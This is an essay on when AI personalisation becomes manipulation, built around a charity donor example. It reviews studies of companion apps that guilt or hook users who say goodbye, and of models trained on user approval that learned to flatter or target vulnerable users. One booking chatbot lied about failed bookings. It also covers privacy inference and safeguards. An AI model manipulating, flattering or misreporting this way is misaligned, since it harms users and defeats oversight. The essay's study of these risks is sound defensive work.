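Appealing to someone's own values is arguably respectful, because people need reasons they can accept. A doctor who recommends an operation to a violinist will explain how it would affect her hands, and would be a worse doctor if he read every patient the same leaflet. A charity that writes to Mara about care likewise treats her as someone with her own concerns, and lets her judge whether they give her reason to donate. A generic letter isn't neutral either, because it appeals to whatever its writer assumes most people value.

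The case against starts from a remark by the philosopher Claudia Mills that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it works. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators leave a person's ability to act for reasons intact and exploit it for their own ends. If he is right, the charity can't defend itself just by saying that the letter worked through Mara's own values, because that could be how the charity used her. Both arguments draw on Kant's principle that one must not treat people merely as means.

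However, Renzo's argument does not imply that all tailoring is manipulative. In his account, a manipulator also interferes with someone's efforts to respond properly to their reasons. A true and relevant story need not do that, and may even help the person respond properly.

Whether the charity's letter manipulates Mara depends largely on what it leaves out. Her concern for her father is a reason to support hospices, but it is also a reason to keep her money, because he may soon need paid care at home. A system that can connect her father with the hospice has enough information to identify both reasons. If it words the letter to keep her from thinking about his care, it uses her concern for her father against him. If it suggests giving only what she can spare after paying for his care, the case that the letter respects her seems stronger than the case that it manipulates her.

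Another worry is sincerity. The political theorist Keith Dowding holds that, ideally, persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This would rule out much moral reframing, such as an argument from patriotism by someone who cares nothing for it. It seems too strict as a general rule. An atheist can honestly remind a Catholic friend what the friend's church teaches about the poor, because the friend accepts that reason and the atheist doesn't pretend to. A charity that uses an AI system could do the same, but Dowding's rule, applied strictly, would forbid every emotional appeal by a system that has no emotions.

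### When no person chose the words

The conditions that Noggle and Klenk propose depend on what the influencer believes, wants or cares about. If an AI system wrote the letter and nobody at the charity read it, it is unclear who the influencer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that tries out different content and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes. The program might well settle on methods that its designers never foresaw and that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them.

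One response is that manipulation needs no intention, and another is that such programs never manipulate anyone. The encyclopedia says many readers will probably dislike both. Some philosophers say instead that technology manipulates only in a looser sense.

Noggle's 1996 condition is hard to apply here. The system may have no standards for what Mara ought to feel, and the charity never tried to make her feel anything in particular. Under his condition, a letter that would be manipulation if a fundraiser had written it might not be manipulation by either the system or the charity. Klenk's condition is easier to apply, because training a system only to raise donations gives it no concern for the donor's reasons. If the charity checked only that the system raised donations before using it, the charity showed no concern for those reasons either.

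Marcia Baron's work supports holding the charity responsible. She argues that wanting a person to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it is enough for manipulation, even without a plan to lead them astray. On that view, the charity can't excuse the timed appeal by saying that the system picked the evening.

### Emotion aroused and emotion displayed

Suppose Mara hesitates, and the charity's chatbot replies that it would be heartbroken if she said no. The story aroused an emotion in Mara by telling her about a family. The chatbot is now displaying an emotion, which it may not have. One message can do both, because a display of sadness often makes other people feel sad or guilty. But Mara's compassion for the family is based on facts about the family, so it is just as well founded if the writer feels nothing. If the chatbot's heartbreak gives her any reason to donate,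 that reason must depend on something about the chatbot.

Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, treat emotional displays as appeals. For example, crying is a request for support, and shouting is a demand that people back off. They call a display genuine if whoever makes it actually has the emotion, and they argue that genuineness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a display to deserve a response. A child who throws a tantrum because he wants sweets for dinner is really angry, but his parents should still serve him dinner instead of sweets. If a robot is programmed to frown and then attack whoever is nearest, anyone who sees it frown should get away, whether or not it is really angry.

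In place of genuineness, they ask which other features go with the display. Four of these could matter to Mara:

- **What the chatbot will do next.** A frown that precedes an attack is worth heeding, but the heartbroken chatbot will presumably do nothing if she refuses.
- **How it judges the situation.** If a system reliably recognised hospices that were about to run out of money, its alarm would be useful information. Heartbreak that appears whenever a donor hesitates is not.
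- **Whether it feels anything.** Díaz and Blatter think there may be no fact of the matter about whether an AI system is conscious. They add that even some likelihood of suffering would give people a precautionary reason to respond.
- **What it wants.** They accept that some AI systems have goals, in the sense of states that push them towards certain outcomes. Goals that resemble basic needs, such as self-preservation or companionship, would matter most morally, but they know of no system that has them.

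The possibility of suffering is the hardest of these to dismiss. But if the charity chose the words because they raise donations, the words are very poor evidence that the chatbot suffers. The chatbot's wish for a donation, if it has one, would matter about as much as a stranger's wish that their basketball team win. Díaz and Blatter also accept that an intention to manipulate can be a reason against responding.

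Feigned emotion is not a new problem, since human canvassers can also pretend to be sad. If the charity believes its chatbot feels nothing but wants Mara to feel guilty for hurting it, the charity meets Noggle's condition just as an insincere canvasser would. Mara knows she is talking to a machine, but people can still feel guilty about refusing one.

Making the emotion real would not help either. Díaz and Blatter warn that companies may have an incentive to give companion chatbots a real need for affection, because users might find them more engaging. Users would then have moral reasons to respond. Similarly, if a charity built a chatbot that really suffered whenever someone refused to donate, Mara would have a reason to donate, but that reason would have nothing to do with hospices.

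The charity could more honestly report the feelings of someone who has them. If a nurse cried after turning a family away, the chatbot can tell Mara that.

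## Risks of systems that model a user's values, and safeguards

A chatbot can tell Mara about the nurse without knowing anything about Mara. But once a company has built a profile of her values, it can keep using that profile long after the letter is sent. The profile could help a system exploit her or learn when flattery works on her. People she would never have told about her values could also see it, and it could guide an agent that acts in her name.

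### Weaponized empathy

Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for what may happen when a chatbot models a user's values but does not serve the user's welfare. Its replies sound caring, but their purpose is to steer the user or draw out more information.

They argue that people are less able to defend themselves against this than against human manipulators. People understand human motives such as money and status, and can watch a face for signs that something is wrong. A chatbot offers only text, its users cannot see what its training rewarded, and it has no reputation to lose. This argument is only partly convincing, because con artists also work by telephone and letter, and the company behind a chatbot does have a reputation to lose. The chatbot in their study had no hidden aim, so the study describes the risk but does not show that it occurs.

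The best evidence of emotional pressure in real products comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many of the apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so the companies that make them have a reason to keep users talking.

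The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in short chats with six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, and two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative. Of the 200 replies collected from each app, the share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31.2%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no human users took part.

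An experiment then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

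| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Uses language of physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims the departure will hurt it | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

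Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 conversations reviewed in which the person had replied, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, so the message counts partly measure attempts to leave.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of emotional pressure, because the neutral goodbye closed the conversation while most of the other replies called for an answer. The experiment did not include a harmless question, such as one about tomorrow's plans, which might also have kept people there for a minute.

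The hint kept people longest but did not make them more likely to say they would quit, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies that fear losing customers may therefore avoid the cruder tactics but still use the most effective one.

In an experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was also as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. None of the replies used anything the chatbot had learned about the person. Exploitation therefore doesn't require a value profile, and it is unknown how much a profile would add. If Mara said goodnight and the chatbot hinted that it had thought of something about her father, she might well stay longer, but these experiments did not test personalised hints.

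### What a system learns from approval

A chatbot can learn to exploit people without anyone planning it. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward comes from users' approval, and some users approve of replies that are bad for them, training encourages the model to give them those replies.

Suppose, with invented figures, that users rate two kinds of reply from 0 to 1:

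| Reply | Users who want validation | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tells the user candidly that they were wrong | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Let *s* be the share of users who want validation. If the model can't tell users apart, agreeing with everyone earns more than being candid with everyone when:

0.9*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) > 0.3*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)

This is true when *s* is more than one in seven. If the model can tell users apart, it earns the most by agreeing with those who want validation and being candid with the rest, however few want validation.

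Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn this kind of targeting. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could identify them from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

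In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the model has no access to what users want. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

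For every ten percentage points added to that share, the model told another three to four percent of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. It still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones about as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. When at-fault posters asked the model to say directly if they were wrong, its approval of them still rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 when they made no request.

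When the model was trained with information about what each user wanted, it sided with at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. A value profile could provide the same kind of information. If Mara's profile listed a need for reassurance about being a good daughter, a model trained on approval might learn to reassure her even when she had treated her brother unfairly. This is an inference from the two studies, since neither trained a model on value profiles and both used simulated users.

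In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, along with other changes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account shows that the model singled out susceptible people, so the incident looks more like the general shift that Zhang and colleagues describe than like targeting.

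Other developers have found similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models in public use, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers therefore did not train directly on predicted approval and used it only as one of several scores for ranking replies. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a 2025 system called RLUF that learned to predict positive reactions improved results with real users, but its developers had to balance this gain against the system's incentive to game the reward.

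### What ordinary text gives away

People can reveal private facts without meaning to. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complained online about waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 recognised this as a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne and correctly inferred that the commuter lived there.

Researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight attributes such as location, income and relationship status. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Software that removes personal details from text did not prevent this, because the models also picked up on local phrases and context. However, the researchers took the correct answers from their own reading of the profiles, so the 85% measures agreement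 with careful human readers, who could have been wrong about some of the people.

Chatbots also store what they infer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. More than 95% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were things users had not explicitly asked it to remember, and it sometimes recorded passing symptoms as permanent diagnoses.

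Staab and colleagues' eight attributes didn't include values, which are harder to infer because people can disagree about the right answer. But even a wrong profile is sensitive, because others may act on it. Suppose Mara's hospital obtained a profile stating that she puts family before her career. A manager might then not tell her about the next promotion. She could miss it because of a mistaken belief that she couldn't correct, since she didn't know anyone held it. Even a correct profile would have exposed something she might have preferred to keep private.

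The profile may also expose people who never used the chatbot. Yun and colleagues point out that their participants discussed a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, which could let the system profile those people too. Mara's remark reveals that her father is ill, though he has not agreed to share that.

Researchers know less about this kind of exposure than about models repeating private text from their training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed dealt with inferring attributes indirectly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adds that earlier studies showed what models can infer, but not how people judge inferences drawn from their own chats. Yun and colleagues' study offers limited evidence on this question. Fourteen of its 20 participants felt no unease at seeing an AI system analyse their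 conversations, though most worried about companies building value profiles.

### Acting in someone's name

AI agents increasingly do things for people, such as answering messages and making bookings, and they can use a profile of the person to infer what that person would want. If an agent makes a decision based on an error in the profile, other people attribute that decision to the person.

Suppose an agent handles Mara's email. Her father has recovered, and another hospital offers her a job in the city she once decided not to move to. The agent declines the offer because her profile still lists him as her first priority. It may then treat its own refusal as further evidence that she doesn't want to move, which would make the next mistake more likely.

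Most of the evidence for this risk concerns inaccurate profiles, not agents that caused harm by using them. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study liked to ask the chatbot provocative questions out of curiosity. Gemini inferred that he wanted power over people and scored him 5 out of 6 for it, while he scored himself 2. He thought the explanation sounded like him, but it exaggerated how much he cared about power. Such a resemblance is dangerous when an agent writes for someone, because friends who recognise the person's style may assume that the person also holds the opinion expressed. Another participant half-joked that if he disappeared, an AI could run his social media without anyone noticing.

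Stereotypes could make the errors systematic. When GPT-4o played men and women in the study by Han and colleagues, it reversed the difference in how much they value tradition. An agent that used stereotypes to fill gaps in what it knew about users might misrepresent many women in the same direction, and each woman would see only her own case.

### Seeing, correcting and limiting the profile

The simplest protection against misrepresentation is to let people see and change their profiles. Yun and colleagues want the process to be visible, limited and reversible. They also recommend showing the reasons for and against each inference, its uncertainty and the remarks it is based on. These details matter because a fluent explanation persuaded one of their participants to doubt his own answer.

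Letting Mara correct her profile does not prevent others from exploiting it, and may help them, since a more accurate profile is more useful for manipulating her. She therefore also needs to be able to delete it.

A system should also mark a value as unknown if the person has never mentioned it and their other remarks give no good evidence about it. This would prevent some errors that come from treating silence as indifference, and an agent could ask Mara about an unknown value before acting. However, a company may try to find out the unknown values by getting people to talk. Staab and colleagues showed in a simulation that a chatbot with a hidden purpose can steer a friendly conversation towards private facts.

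Limits on memory reduce both exposure and misrepresentation. A chatbot could keep a dated note that Mara's father was ill this winter and delete it after a few months, instead of recording that she puts family before her career. That would have prevented the mistake about the job offer. Memory limits may also reduce flattery a little, because OpenAI found that memory made it worse in some cases. But they cannot stop a model from drawing inferences within a single conversation, and the companion chatbot's hint worked without long-term memory.

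### Consent before persuasion

Guarding against exploitation requires limits on how a company uses what it knows about its users. Yun and colleagues propose separating a chatbot's supportive content from its suggestions and telling users what the suggestions are for. A company could also ask for separate permission before using someone's values to persuade them. Mara might be glad for a chatbot to remember her father when she needs comfort, but not for a charity to use the same information to ask her for money.

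The boundary is not always clear, because a chatbot that reminds Mara how much she values caring for others may comfort her and, ten minutes later, make her more willing to donate. A firmer rule would keep information from supportive conversations out of fundraising systems unless she transfers it herself. Permission buried in a long privacy policy would provide little protection, because few people would know they had given it.

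### Testing for manipulation before release

Consent does not address what a model learns in training, so developers also need to test its behaviour. Averaging results over all users can hide manipulation of a few. If a model manipulates only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and even if it includes two, they will hardly affect the average.

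Standard tests have missed these problems. The models Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate often scored no worse than before on tests of flattery and toxicity, and the shift Zhang and colleagues found hardly showed on the usual tests either. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before releasing its GPT-4o update, and its other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial liked the model. It has since promised to consider blocking a release over such behaviour.

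A better test is to give the model the same request from two people who differ only in their profiles, and check whether the more vulnerable person gets worse advice. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing separately with people who were at fault and including a request for honesty. For companion apps, testers could say goodbye to the app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

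Fixing the behaviour is harder than finding it. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a booking task, a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

Developers' formal thresholds mostly concern much larger harms. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale. A chatbot that kept lonely people talking or got too much money out of Mara could fall far below it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving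 persuasion to its other policies.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. Three of its provisions are relevant:

- **Manipulative techniques.** The Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.
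- **Exploited vulnerabilities.** It bans systems that materially distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.
- **Emotion recognition.** It bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a heartbeat.

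Article 5 does not ban inferring values from text. A system that inferred from Mara's chats that she values benevolence would not be recognising emotions in the Act's sense. The company could still break the law by how it used that inference. If Mara lived in an EU country and a charity used an invented family to get her savings, the ban on deceptive techniques might apply. It would probably not apply to a small monthly donation, because the harm would be hard to call significant. The listed vulnerabilities do not include love for a sick father, though serious debt might count as an economic situation.

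Data protection law applies more directly to the profile. As Staab and colleagues note, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, including information about their cultural or social identity. An inferred profile linked to Mara's name fits this definition even if it is wrong. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and to object to profiling for direct marketing. But Mara can use these rights only if she knows or suspects that the profile exists.

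### The cost to helpful personalisation

These restrictions could also prevent uses that people want. In Yun and colleagues' study, some participants used the system's imitations of them to notice habits they wanted to change. By the end, a quarter of participants had come to strongly agree that chatbots can help people understand their own thoughts and feelings. The study had no comparison group, so this is weak evidence of a benefit, but it would be wrong to assume there is none.

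Most of the safeguards still allow such uses. Someone who asks a chatbot to reflect on their values has already agreed to it, and can see and correct the result. Charities would lose little under the rule on persuasion, because the evidence that personalisation makes appeals stronger is inconsistent. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users say goodbye without pressuring them to stay. However, Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it may have had less reason to keep people talking.

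Limits on memory have a more serious drawback. If the chatbot doesn't retain what Mara told it last month, she has to explain her father's illness again, and it may not detect that she has become steadily more exhausted. The choice is hers, and she could reasonably let it keep notes on their conversations, but that gives the charity no right to read them.
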